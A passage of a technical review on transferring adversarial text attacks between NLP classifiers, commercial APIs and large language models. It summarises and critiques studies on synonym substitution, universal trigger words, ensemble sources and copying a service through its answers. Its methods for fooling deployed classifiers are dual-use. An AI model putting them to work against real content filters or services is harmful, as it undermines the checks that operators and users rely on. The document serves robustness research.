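Another reason for BERT's robustness as a victim, according to Yuan and colleagues, is that its predictions depend on more of the words. In the "Storage" example, the synonym "depot" lowered the log-probability of the correct label by more than 1 in six of the twelve word-level models. In one of them it fell by 6.38, which divides the probability by about 590. In the BERT group it fell by at most 0.01. This fits their explanation, but the example is a single news item.

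### Transfer between embeddings

Grouping the same AG News results by type of input gives these rates, with the victims in the rows and the sources in the columns:

| Victim | Random | GloVe | word2vec | fastText | Character | ELMo | BERT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.457 | 0.481 | 0.473 | 0.481 | 0.261 | 0.406 | 0.348 | 0.415 |
| GloVe | 0.389 | 0.503 | 0.413 | 0.442 | 0.233 | 0.379 | 0.329 | 0.384 |
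| word2vec | 0.445 | 0.489 | 0.472 | 0.482 | 0.256 | 0.401 | 0.343 | 0.413 |
| fastText | 0.434 | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.488 | 0.256 | 0.405 | 0.348 | 0.412 |
| Character | 0.214 | 0.219 | 0.216 | 0.222 | 0.386 | 0.256 | 0.328 | 0.263 |
| ELMo | 0.315 | 0.336 | 0.316 | 0.330 | 0.300 | 0.679 | 0.408 | 0.383 |
| BERT | 0.166 | 0.174 | 0.165 | 0.169 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 0.396 | 0.210 |
| Average | 0.346 | 0.385 | 0.360 | 0.373 | 0.268 | 0.392 | 0.357 | 0.354 |

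Yuan and colleagues conclude that pre-training either the word embeddings or the whole network makes a victim model more robust to transferred attacks. For static embeddings the benefit is small. The average transfer rate is 0.415 for victims with random embeddings, 0.413 for word2vec, 0.412 for fastText and 0.384 for GloVe. The main evidence is the BERT group's average of 0.210, but pre-training is only one of several differences between that group and the other models.

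The choice of embedding matters slightly more for the source. Attacks made on GloVe models transfer at an average rate of 0.385, compared with 0.346 for attacks made on models with random embeddings. They fool the random-embedding models more often (0.481) than attacks made on those models do (0.457). Perhaps the greedy search has to make more damaging edits to fool a GloVe model. Another possibility is that GloVe gives related words similar vectors, which might make the loss less irregular and the model a better source in the sense that Demontis and colleagues describe.

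Word-level models thus share many weaknesses even when they don't share an embedding table. GloVe models are the clearest exception, since they are more vulnerable to attacks from other GloVe models (0.503) than from the other word-level models (0.389 to 0.442). Li and colleagues, who studied universal texts, attribute more of the transfer to pre-trained embeddings.

Sharing ELMo has a much stronger effect. Attacks made on one ELMo model fool another 67.9% of the time, by far the highest rate in the table, even though the average covers LSTMs, bidirectional LSTMs and CNNs. Attacks from other kinds of model fool ELMo models only 30% to 41% of the time. ELMo is itself a large pre-trained network, so classifiers built on it share most of their computation, whereas a static embedding table supplies only the input vectors.

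### Attacking several models at once

An attacker who trains several source models can look for edits that fool them all. Yuan and colleagues average the scores that the models in this ensemble give each label, then attack the average as if it came from a single model. The approach follows a 2016 image study by Liu and colleagues, who found that targeted attacks made on one model almost never produced the target label on another, but a large share did when made on several models.

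*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains the advantage by comparing source models to training examples. The attacker wants a high average loss over all the models that might be the victim, but can compute the average only over N sources. With one source, the search may exploit a quirk that no other model has, much as a classifier can memorise a tiny training set. Yao and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap between the attack's average loss and the best possible, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N and is lower if the sources are less dependent on one another. In their experiments, on images, attacks also succeeded more often with more sources.

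The pool allows far too many combinations to attack each one. Yuan and colleagues therefore score an ensemble S using the transfer rates that they have already measured between single models:

score(S) = average over victims t of [ max over members s of r(s, t) ]

Here r(s, t) is the transfer rate from s to t, or the lowest such rate if there are several attacks. The score thus matches each victim with the ensemble member whose attacks fool it most often. A genetic algorithm searches for a high-scoring ensemble. It merges two good ensembles, draws a new one at random from the merged set, and sometimes swaps a member for another model from the pool.

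The averages in the table above illustrate how this works if we treat each of the seven input types as one model. GloVe alone scores 0.385. Adding ELMo raises the score to 0.445, mostly through better results on ELMo victims. Adding BERT raises it to 0.481, and then adding a character-level model raises it to 0.490. The three remaining types add nothing, because attacks made on GloVe models already fool those victims more often than attacks made on models of the victims' own type.

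For AG News under the greedy attack, the algorithm chose an ELMo LSTM and a GloVe CNN as its two-model ensemble. Its four-model ensemble consisted of an ELMo model, a GloVe model, a fastText model and RoBERTa. For comparison, a senior researcher picked ensembles by hand, starting with a random-embedding LSTM and a character-level CNN. That pair of input types scores only 0.373 in the simplified calculation. The algorithm's ensembles transferred better than the researcher's in most tests, especially the small ensembles.

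Beyond six members, each extra model added less and less for both datasets and both attacks. The simplified calculation suggests one reason, which is that the pool contains only a few distinct kinds of model and a small ensemble soon covers them. Diminishing gains also occur in more varied pools. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used ensembles of 1 to 64 image classifiers and found that the success rate followed

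success rate = α log T + C

where T is the number of members and α and C depend on the victim and the target class. With natural logarithms, the second member adds 0.69α and the seventh only 0.15α.

In some of Yuan and colleagues' tests, attacks made on an ensemble fooled the remaining models at a rate above the average base transfer rate. A varied set of other models can therefore be a better source of attacks than a single copy of the victim. However, the remaining models were not entirely new to the algorithm, which had used their transfer rates to choose the ensemble.

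Yuan and colleagues' method, which derived replacement rules from a six-member ensemble, did less well in a later test. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, tried it on AG News, apparently with ensembles of four, and it succeeded on only 22% to 24% of texts against BERT, an LSTM and a CNN. The smaller ensembles and a stricter limit on edits may both have contributed to the lower success rate.

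## Transfer of universal texts between models with shared embeddings

Universal texts test the shared-embedding explanation more directly than edited texts do, because the search for them picks words straight from the embedding table. If the explanation is right, those words should fail against classifiers with a different table.

### A new embedding with the same weakness

Wallace and colleagues tried this on SNLI with three models. Two of them, ESIM and Decomposable Attention, use GloVe vectors. ESIM reads the sentences with bidirectional LSTMs, while Decomposable Attention has no recurrent layers and compares the two sentences word by word. They averaged the gradients of these two models to find single words to put in front of the hypothesis. The third model, a Decomposable Attention network with ELMo embeddings, was not used in the search.

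Without an attack, the unseen model labelled 90.9% of entailment pairs correctly. Each of the five best words ("nobody", "never", "sad", "scared" and "championship") cut this to between 0.15% and 1.01%. The average drops in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Correct label | ESIM, GloVe | Decomposable Attention, GloVe | Decomposable Attention, ELMo (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 88.7 | 89.0 | 90.3 |
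| Neutral | 80.9 | 63.7 | 64.1 |
| Contradiction | 8.0 | 18.2 | 19.4 |

The two Decomposable Attention models differ mainly in their embeddings, and the ELMo version, which the search did not use, lost slightly more accuracy on every label. The accuracy losses of the two GloVe models differed much more, although the search used both. Architecture therefore mattered more than the embedding in this experiment. ELMo classifiers often also receive a static vector for each word, so the models may still have shared some of their input. But a simpler explanation for the transfer is that all three models learned from SNLI, and many of the attack words are among its strongest artifacts.

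Transfer can still vary a lot from word to word. Singla and colleagues searched for attack words using only ESIM, then tested them on Decomposable Attention. Both models used GloVe vectors. "Cats" left both models with about 0.7% accuracy on entailment pairs, but "whatsoever" left ESIM with 0.6% and Decomposable Attention with 43%. On neutral pairs, "orangutan" cut ESIM's accuracy from 88% to 12%, but Decomposable Attention's only from 80% to 75%. Sharing both embeddings and training data doesn't guarantee transfer, and testing only one attack per pair of models could easily give an unrepresentative result.

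### Partial transfer in question answering

On SQuAD, where the attack inserts a false answer surrounded by other words, Wallace and colleagues searched on BiDAF, a question-answering model with GloVe vectors. They then tried the sequences on three other models: QANet, which has a different architecture, and two versions of BiDAF, one with ELMo and one that also reads words character by character. In a second search, they used two copies of BiDAF with different random initialisations. The success rates, in per cent, were:

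| False answer and surrounding words | BiDAF (source) | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "january 2014", no other words | 28.6 | 19.2 | 26.5 | 7.7 |
| Words found on one copy | 44.0 | 20.8 | 31.4 | 18.0 |
| Words found on two copies | 39.4 | 25.1 | 24.8 | 18.4 |
| High-PMI words | 29.1 | 19.9 | 32.3 | 12.1 |
| "new york", no other words | 16.9 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
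| Words found on one copy | 46.7 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 |
| Words found on two copies | 42.9 | 14.4 | 30.7 | 8.4 |
| High-PMI words | 19.9 | 16.1 | 21.5 | 8.2 |

Some of the apparent transfer comes from the false answer itself. When the false answer was a date, the date alone fooled QANet 19.2% of the time. Adding the words found on one copy of BiDAF raised that rate by only 1.6 percentage points, compared with 15.4 points on that copy itself. When the false answer was "new york", the added words raised the rate by 29.8 points on the source model and by 4.0 to 9.2 points on the other models.

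The search evidently fits its words to details of one model. Adding a second copy as a source raised the "new york" attack's success against the ELMo version from 5.9% to 30.7%, even though both sources had the same architecture and kind of embedding. Removing words could also raise the success rate. The shortened sequence "where new york where where where" fooled the ELMo version 51.3% of the time, and shortening a sequence around "january 2014" raised the rate from 31.4% to 42.8%. On the original BiDAF, every removal weakened the attack. This contrast is a sign of overfitting to the source, but the shortened attacks are not pure transfer, because Wallace and colleagues queried the ELMo model to decide which words to remove.

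High-PMI words added little on BiDAF, but on QANet and the ELMo version they often did as well as the words from the gradient search. They come from the training data alone, so they can't overfit to one network. The comparison is somewhat biased in their favor because they are the best of 20 random selections, judged by average success on all the models.

### The transfer table for static embeddings and BERT

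Li and colleagues generated universal texts on three LSTMs, one each with fastText, GloVe and frozen BERT embeddings. To test transfer, they tried each text on nine classifiers that combined the same three embeddings with three encoders.

To correct for victims that are easy to fool with any attack, the researchers divided each success rate by that of an attack made directly on the victim:

normalised transfer rate = success rate of the transferred text / success rate of a direct attack

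In their example, a text from the fastText LSTM fools the BERT LSTM on 6% of Yelp reviews, while a direct attack succeeds on 14%. The normalised rate is 0.06 / 0.14, or about 0.44 in their table, which presumably uses unrounded figures. All the normalised rates are below, with the sources in the columns:

| Victim | Yelp: fastText LSTM | Yelp: GloVe LSTM | Yelp: BERT LSTM | SST-2: fastText LSTM | SST-2: GloVe LSTM | SST-2: BERT LSTM |
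|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText, LSTM | 1 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| fastText, CNN | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| fastText, self-attention | 0.42 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| GloVe, LSTM | 0.20 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
| GloVe, CNN | 0 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| GloVe, self-attention | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| BERT, LSTM | 0.44 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |
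| BERT, CNN | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.16 |
| BERT, self-attention | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.56 |

On Yelp, the text from the fastText LSTM transfers well to the fastText CNN (0.80) and moderately to fastText self-attention (0.42), but reaches at most 0.20 on the GloVe classifiers. Li and colleagues conclude that universal texts tend to transfer best between models with the same pre-trained embeddings.

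On SST-2, the same kind of source reaches 0.70 to 1.00 on the GloVe classifiers. Transfer there depends much more on whether a classifier uses static embeddings or BERT than on which static embeddings it uses.

For the fastText and GloVe sources on Yelp, the normalised rate averages 0.57 on victims that differ from the source only in the encoder and 0.26 on victims that differ only in the static table. On SST-2, the averages are 0.97 and 0.83.

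### Rates above 1 and rates that may be ordinary mistakes

Two of the rates for the BERT source are above 1, which is possible because a direct attack uses the best text that one search found, and better text may exist. The self-attention classifier with BERT has a direct success rate of 15% or 16% on SST-2, depending on the search. A normalised rate of 1.56 therefore means that the text transferred from another model succeeded about 25% of the time, more often than the text found on the classifier itself.

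Three words that Singla and colleagues took from an LSTM with word2vec vectors also cut an ELMo classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 32%, and three other words cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.9% to 35%. Wallace and colleagues had attacked a similar classifier directly with a four-character string, which left its accuracy at about 52% on both kinds of review. The normalised rate for positive reviews would be about 1.4, although the words used on them included "useless", which is itself negative.

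A low direct success rate can also make ordinary mistakes look like transfer. The fastText and GloVe texts produced almost the same normalised rates on all three BERT classifiers, such as 0.44 and 0.43 on Yelp, although their effects on the other victims were very different. Most likely, neither text affected the BERT classifiers, and the BERT LSTM mislabels about 6% of the reviews even without them. If so, the researchers' example of a normalised rate doesn't reflect any transfer.

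The transfer between BERT classifiers on SST-2 is more convincing, because ordinary mistakes can't account for the difference in success rates. The text from the BERT LSTM fooled the other two BERT classifiers 23% to 29% of the time, while the texts from classifiers with static embeddings fooled them at most about 2% of the time.

The normalised rates also depend on which direct attack is the denominator. The 0.14 in the example matches the better of the two single-text searches. Against the GloVe CNN on Yelp, that search reached 37%, compared with 91% for the baseline search. The GloVe LSTM's text has a normalised rate of 0.31 on both the GloVe CNN and the fastText LSTM. With the baseline search as the denominator, these rates would be about 0.13 and 0.21, and the text would seem to transfer better to the fastText LSTM, which uses a different embedding.

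### Shared vectors, vocabulary or training data

Classifiers with the same embedding often have other things in common, such as training data. All nine victims for each dataset learned from the same examples, which may be why so many attacks transfer on SST-2. But shared training data cannot explain why some victims are more vulnerable than others to the same text.

The source and victim may not even need to share a dataset. Song and colleagues transferred their natural-sounding phrases between two LSTMs, one trained on SST and the other on IMDB. Accuracy fell by 18 to 29 percentage points on IMDB and by 30 to 34 on SST. Both datasets contain film reviews, so the classifiers could have learned similar associations from different texts. They may also have shared pre-trained vectors.

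Differences in vocabulary could explain part of the divide between static embeddings and BERT. BERT's vocabulary has more whole words than the SST-2 word list, so at least 5,600 words available for an attack on BERT would be missing from the static classifiers' vocabulary. The Yelp list is more than 40 times as long as the SST-2 list and probably contains nearly all of these words. Consistent with this explanation, texts from the BERT LSTM transferred better to static classifiers on Yelp (0.02 to 0.37) than on SST-2 (0 to 0.10).

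The difference between fastText and GloVe on Yelp is harder to explain in this way, because these classifiers use the same word list. Many rare spellings in Yelp reviews probably have no GloVe vector, so a word found with fastText might carry no information for a GloVe classifier. But attacks also transferred poorly from GloVe to fastText, so the most plausible cause is the vectors themselves. With a huge vocabulary, the search can choose very rare words that barely appeared in the training data, and the effect of such a word depends mostly on its vector in the frozen embedding table.

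Static embeddings and BERT can also share more weaknesses than the table suggests. Song and colleagues found that phrases generated on an LSTM lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by 51 points on negative reviews but only 14 on positive ones. Phrases generated on BERT lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 25 and 41 points, respectively. Li and colleagues tested only attacks that make positive reviews look negative, the case where the LSTM's phrases did little harm to BERT.

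Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, removed the shared training data. They searched for harmful words using only RoBERTa and Wikipedia text with hidden words for the model to predict. They then attacked classifiers built from RoBERTa for six tasks, including sentiment, news topics and fake news. These prompt-based classifiers still filled in a hidden word, as in "It was ___", and converted the prediction into a label. Each had learned from only 16 or 64 examples per class.

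The attack counts as a success if any of three five-word sequences changes a correct label. It succeeded 49.9% of the time on average, compared with about 18% for random words. The sequences also worked on classifiers built from BERT about 41% of the time. Many are leftover text from web pages, such as "Videos Loading Replay", and Xu and colleagues think the models learned false associations from poorly cleaned pre-training text. Pre-training can therefore give classifiers for different tasks the same weaknesses.

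These weaknesses did not carry over to ordinary fine-tuned classifiers, which predict the label from a summary vector. Against these classifiers, a version of the attack adapted to the summary vector succeeded about 9% of the time, compared with 7% for random words. Fine-tuning changed the summary vector so much that the words found on the original model lost their effect. Prompt-based classifiers also became more resistant with more training examples. Sharing pre-trained weights seems to matter most when a classifier stays close to the pre-trained model, as the frozen classifiers of Li and colleagues do.

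An attacker can also exploit a public embedding without a source classifier. Pal and Tople (2020), in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, queried a victim model to learn which words push it towards each label, then trained a second model to predict the scores of other words. They used these scores and the public GloVe vectors to replace words in individual texts, and the attack succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews and 80% of news articles. Fine-tuning the embedding did not stop it. They conclude that public embeddings make classifiers more vulnerable, but they compared their results with older attacks by other researchers, so the higher success rates may come from their method. Because the attack queries the victim, it is also not transfer in the strict sense.

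### Why two studies disagree about architecture

Li and colleagues note that Yuan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, namely that a difference in architecture reduces transfer more than a difference in embeddings. The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Li and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The same three words in front of every text | Synonyms chosen separately for each text |
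| Datasets | SST-2 and Yelp | MR and AG News |
| Source models | 3, all LSTMs | 63 |
| Static embeddings | Frozen | Pre-trained at the start, possibly trained further |
| Texts tested on the victim | All suitable test texts | Only edited texts that fooled the source |
| What counts as success | The target class | Any wrong label |
| Correction for easy victims | Divide by the direct success rate | Subtract the base transfer rate |

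The two corrections can rank the same results differently. In the following example from Yelp, the source is the fastText LSTM. The direct success rate stands in for the base transfer rate, because Li and colleagues did not attack a second copy of each victim:

| Victim | Direct success rate | Transferred text | After division | Loss by subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText, CNN | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
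| BERT, LSTM | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| BERT, self-attention | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

The attack transfers best to the fastText CNN and not at all to self-attention with BERT when transfer is measured by division. Subtraction gives self-attention with BERT the smallest loss, although the attack never worked on it. Subtraction favours victims that are hard to fool, because their direct success rate is already low and cannot fall much further. Division avoids this problem but exaggerates small differences when the direct success rate is close to zero.

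In the data of Yuan and colleagues, the ranking can also change depending on whether success rates are subtracted or divided. Attacks from GloVe models fool ELMo models 33.6% of the time, compared with 67.9% for attacks made within the ELMo group. For the BERT group, the corresponding rates are 17.4% and 39.6%. The ELMo models therefore show the larger loss by subtraction (0.343 against 0.222) but the higher transfer rate by division (0.49 against 0.44).

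Even so, the choice of correction probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement. On AG News, changing the architecture reduced transfer 2.3 times as much as changing the embedding did, and many of the same victims appear in both comparisons, so dividing probably wouldn't reverse the order. The pattern is also much the same for the fastText and GloVe classifiers on Yelp without any correction. For example, the fastText LSTM's text fooled the other two fastText classifiers about 78% and 41% of the time, but fooled the GloVe classifiers at most 18% of the time.

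The choice of source models is a more serious problem. With static embeddings, LSTMs were harder to attack on sentiment than the other two encoders. An attack from an LSTM could therefore fool the others just because they are easier to fool, which would hide any effect of architecture. Attacks made on a CNN and tried on an LSTM would be a better test, but the table has none.

The transfer table also appears to be based on only six texts, one for each source and dataset. Given the variation between "cats" and "whatsoever", a difference between two of its cells deserves little weight. Yuan and colleagues used 500 edited texts from each source, so their averages depend much less on individual words.

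The kind of attack may explain some of the remaining disagreement. A universal search can choose any word whose embedding makes it harmful. A synonym attack has far fewer candidates and must change words that matter in the given text, so it probably depends more on what the models learned from the labels. Further training would also move the vectors according to those labels and make different embedding tables more alike. Both conclusions could then be correct for the models and attacks they are based on.

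Both studies found that attacks transfer between models that share a contextual embedding, but transfer poorly from static-embedding models to BERT. On film reviews, both also found that attacks lost fairly little effectiveness when transferred between models with different static embeddings. The strongest evidence that the choice of static embedding matters comes from Yelp, which Yuan and colleagues did not test.

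### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would run both kinds of attack on the same classifiers. Three encoders (an LSTM, a CNN and self-attention), three embedding tables (random, GloVe and fastText) and two training methods (frozen and fine-tuned) give 18 combinations. Three copies of each would give 54 classifiers per dataset, fewer than the 63 in the pool. Every classifier would serve as both source and victim, and each universal search would run many times to produce different texts.

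Each explanation predicts a different result:

- If shared vectors cause the transfer, changing the table should reduce it even when the attack uses only words that all the tables contain. The loss should be larger for frozen tables than for fine-tuned ones.
- If vocabulary is the cause, the loss should disappear once the attack uses only those common words.
- If training data is the cause, two classifiers with the same table should share fewer weaknesses when they learn from different datasets for the same task, such as film and restaurant reviews.
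- If the kind of attack explains the disagreement, universal texts should lose more from a change of table and synonym attacks more from a change of encoder.

The researchers would need to report raw success rates, any corrected ones, and the error rates with no attack and with random words. They should include a topic dataset as well as a sentiment one, since static embeddings affected the two tasks so differently under direct attack. They could then test BERT separately, limiting the attack to words that its tokenizer keeps whole. The extreme case is a single model that serves many tasks. Liu and colleagues found in 2026 that, in this setting, a suffix made for one task flipped 90% to 100% of decisions in five others.

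## Tests on commercial services and large language models

A company that sells text classification as an online service rarely says which network it uses, where the embeddings came from or what data it trained on. Tests on these services show whether attacks transfer in practice, when researchers haven't matched the source model to the victim. They can't show why an attack transfers, because researchers can't change one component of the service at a time. The provider can also replace the model at any time, so researchers can't be sure of repeating an old test exactly.

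Large language models that label texts from written instructions raise the same problem. Their training data is mostly unknown and may include the public datasets that researchers use for the tests.

### Film reviews sent to four services

*TextBugger* (2018) describes an attack that edits a text until it fools a local classifier. Most of the edits are small changes of spelling, such as "0" for "o", in words that matter to the label, such as "awful". The researchers made edited film reviews on three classifiers of their own and sent them to commercial sentiment services. The success rates, in per cent, were:

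| Reviews | Source model | IBM | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Logistic regression | 14.5 | 24.8 | 15.1 | 19.0 |
| IMDB | CNN | 21.2 | 31.4 | 20.4 | 20.0 |
| IMDB | LSTM | 27.3 | 26.7 | 27.4 | 25.1 |
| MR | Logistic regression | 22.4 | 39.5 | 31.3 | 29.8 |
| MR | CNN | 25.3 | 28.2 | 21.0 | 20.5 |
| MR | LSTM | 21.9 | 17.7 | 22.5 | 18.7 |

Attacks transferred to the services at an average rate of 23% for IMDB and 25% for MR, the same as among the researchers' own three classifiers, which had all learned from the same reviews. Shared training data therefore gave no visible advantage, perhaps because a misspelling removes a clue from almost any model that works with whole words. We also can't infer the services' architecture from these rates, because attacks from the LSTM transferred best on IMDB and worst on MR, while those from logistic regression did the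 reverse.

The edits seldom misled people, who gave the original label to 94.9% of a mixed sample of edited texts and 95.5% of unaltered texts. *TextBugger* also reports transfer to services that detect toxic comments.

### Copying a classifier through its answers

An attacker who can query a service can also train a source model to imitate it. To test this, He and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT classifier to stand in for a commercial service. They then made a copy by fine-tuning a second public BERT on the probabilities that the first returned for texts from a similar field. At the prices Google then charged, the queries would have cost between $7 and $520, depending on the dataset. The copy was 90.5% accurate on AG News, compared with 94.5% for the original.

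Typing errors chosen using the copy fooled the original on 35.5% of Yelp reviews, 47.5% of AG News items, 48.6% of Trustpilot reviews and 64.9% of blog posts sorted by topic. Three other attacks did worse on every dataset. He and colleagues take this as evidence that copying makes a service more vulnerable, but they apparently made those attacks on the copy too, so the results compare attack methods, not the effect of copying. Measuring that effect would require a control they did not include, in which the attacks are made on a BERT that was not trained on the original's answers.

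Another of their tests better isolates the effect of copying. Transfer on AG News fell from 47.5% to 33.0% when the victim returned only labels, and rose to 53.3% when it returned smoothed probabilities. The copy's accuracy stayed between 90.0% and 90.9%. Both models started from the same pre-trained BERT each time, so shared pre-training can't explain all of the transfer. The copy must also pick up weaknesses from the victim's answers, and more detailed answers pass on more of them.

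Shared pre-training probably still contributes to transfer. Attacks from the smaller BERT transferred better to the larger BERT than to RoBERTa or XLNet. The two BERTs have different weights but the same vocabulary, pre-training text and method. However, RoBERTa and XLNet may be harder to fool in general, and we can't rule that out without testing each on attacks made against another model of its own type.

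### The same attack on small classifiers, services and language models

The SEP-Attack study by Liu and colleagues (ACM Web Conference, 2026) used one method on all three kinds of victim. They trained BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a CNN on MR, AG News, Yelp and IMDB, and tested attacks on 500 texts from each dataset. They used the other four models as sources when attacking BERT, the LSTM or the CNN. They used every model except BERT as a source when attacking the outside systems.

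SEP-Attack weights the source models in several different ways, rather than equally, so that some of the edited texts exploit mainly the weaknesses of one source model and some those of another. It then favours texts that remain effective when a few more words change, since a text that works in only one exact wording may not work on another model. The victim model receives up to ten texts per input, and the attack succeeds if any of them changes a correct label.

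The table compares it with an older ensemble attack, which runs TextFooler on the combined sources, and with the replacement rules of Yuan and colleagues. Success rates are in per cent:

| Victim | AG News: ensemble | AG News: rules | AG News: SEP-Attack | Yelp: ensemble | Yelp: rules | Yelp: SEP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.7 | 22.4 | 58.8 | 27.5 | 42.7 | 93.0 |
| LSTM | 6.4 | 23.5 | 63.2 | 30.0 | 52.8 | 93.6 |
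| CNN | 16.3 | 22.2 | 63.7 | 27.0 | 52.7 | 82.9 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 10.3 | 18.8 | 38.7 | 9.1 | 12.2 | 65.0 |
| Mistral, 7B | 16.5 | 20.4 | 41.6 | 16.8 | 22.3 | 72.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.8 | 15.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 | 14.5 | 64.4 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | – | 18.6 | 9.8 | 64.1 |
| Google Cloud | – | – | – | 16.5 | 18.6 | 75.3 |

SEP-Attack succeeded 70% to 79% of the time on MR and about 99% of the time on IMDB, the other two datasets, which were used only for the small classifiers. Long reviews give a synonym attack more words to change. The MR results need some caution, because the CNN's reported accuracy of 94.6% is far above what Kim's CNNs reached on similar reviews.

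These rates count an attack as successful if any of its ten edited texts fools the model, whereas ordinary transfer rates count each text separately. If only one of the ten texts worked in each successful attack on GPT-3.5, the 64.4% success rate on Yelp would mean that 6.4% of the texts fooled the model. The true share could be anywhere between 6.4% and 64.4%. The older attacks were also allowed ten texts, but they seem designed to produce one per input, so they may have benefited less.

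The varied weightings and the selection step contribute little. Against BERT on AG News, the attack succeeded 57.3% of the time with random weightings and 58.4% without the selection step, compared with 58.8% for the full method. The Yelp figures are less useful because the paper gives both 93.0% and 99.1% for the full method. Most of the gain over the older attacks must come from something else. It may come from the search, which first changes more words than the limit allows and then restores the least useful ones, or from having ten different texts to try.

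BERT was barely harder to fool than the LSTM or the CNN. In the pool of 63 models, attacks from LSTMs and CNNs had transferred poorly to BERT and related models. Here, the models used to generate attacks on BERT included ALBERT and RoBERTa, which probably removed much of BERT's advantage.

The commercial services and large language models were harder to fool than the small classifiers. SEP-Attack's average success rate fell from 90% on the small classifiers to 68% on these systems for Yelp, and from 62% to 38% for AG News. Unlike the small classifiers, these systems had not been trained on the same examples as the source models, at least not in the same way. The replacement rules' success rate fell even more on Yelp, from 49% to 15%, as we would expect if the rules exploit associations particular to that training set. But on AG News it fell only from 23% to 18%. The services and language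 models also differ from the small classifiers in size, architecture and pre-training, so none of these drops measures the effect of training data alone.

Liu and colleagues sent only 100 reviews to each service, so the rates for SEP-Attack have a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points. On Google Cloud, SEP-Attack clearly beat the best attack that could query the service 100 times (75.3% against 37.1%). On Alibaba Cloud, the difference could be due to chance (64.1% against 59.8%).

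Some of the edits also damage the text. In one film review "good performances" became "adequate performances", which is weaker praise, and "an engaging story" became "an implicate story". The paper has no human ratings, so we can't tell how many of the successful attacks exposed real errors.

### Old adversarial texts and newer language models

GPT-3.5 is a weak model by current standards. Tests from 2025 cover stronger models, but those models are also now well behind the best in use.

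*Adversarial GLUE* (2021) introduced AdvGLUE, a fixed set of texts edited to fool BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. The researchers kept only texts that fooled all three, then had people confirm that the labels were still correct. A large language model's errors on this set therefore measure how well attacks transfer from small encoders. *DecodingTrust* (2023) added a larger set, AdvGLUE++, made by attacking three open language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

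Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025), in *aiXamine*, tested commercial language models on both sets. They give no matching scores for unaltered texts, but another of their tests provides a rough control, using SST-2 sentences with misspellings and extra spaces that were not designed to fool any model. RTE, in the last two columns, asks whether one sentence entails another. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

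| Model | SST-2: misspelled | SST-2: AdvGLUE | SST-2: AdvGLUE++ | MultiNLI: AdvGLUE | MultiNLI: AdvGLUE++ | RTE: AdvGLUE | RTE: AdvGLUE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 92.0 | 63.5 | 78.5 | 74.4 | 60.9 | 91.4 | 43.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 77.7 | 45.4 | 87.7 | 47.8 |
| Grok 3 | 94.5 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 53.7 | 27.9 | 90.1 | 46.6 |
| GPT-4o | 92.9 | 66.2 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 35.8 | 90.1 | 46.7 |

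On sentiment, the four models were 15 to 28 points less accurate on texts made to fool small encoders than on the misspelled sentences. Attacks from the BERT era therefore still fooled much larger models, far more often than random noise did. The gap may overstate the effect of the edits, because sentences that can be made to fool three encoders were probably harder than average before they were edited. AdvGLUE has only 576 texts across five tasks, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points.

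On MultiNLI and RTE, attacks made on other language models transferred better than attacks made on small encoders, but on sentiment they did less harm. The RTE scores are suspicious because all four models scored between 43% and 48%, slightly worse than guessing, which could mean that many of the edits changed the correct answer.

*DecodingTrust* compares models' accuracy on edited and unaltered texts. On texts edited to attack Alpaca, one of its source models, GPT-3.5 averaged 49% accuracy and GPT-4 averaged 56%. These scores were 30 and 32 percentage points lower than on the unaltered texts.

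### A source model trained on 50 answers

Wang, Liang and colleagues (*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, 2025) attacked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with texts made on one small source model. They had the victim model label 50 texts, sorted the results into three clusters, and trained a 12-layer self-attention network to predict the cluster. They then replaced words with synonyms that pushed this network's prediction towards the cluster least like the original text.

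The victim models changed their label 45.5% of the time when classifying emotions in tweets and 41.4% of the time when grading film reviews on a five-point scale. With five edited texts per input, both rates rose to 69%.

Any change of label counts as a success, so an attack on a film review succeeds even if the grade moves only from "positive" to "very positive". The source model can't have learned much from the victim. It was trained on 50 texts in three passes, with 32 texts per update, so it received only six updates, each of which would change a weight by roughly 0.00005. Either earlier pre-training guided the attack, or labels this fine change easily whichever words the attacker replaces. Replacing random words with synonyms would help to separate these explanations. Sending the unaltered text twice would also be useful, because a language model can label the same text differently each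 time.

Wang and colleagues also tried Claude as the source model, and the attack became about 23% less effective. The attacker probably had less information to guide the search on Claude, because a commercial model may return only a label, while the small 12-layer network gives a probability for every candidate word. The drop therefore may not mean that similarity between models is unimportant, even though Claude is presumably much more like GPT-4o than the small network is.
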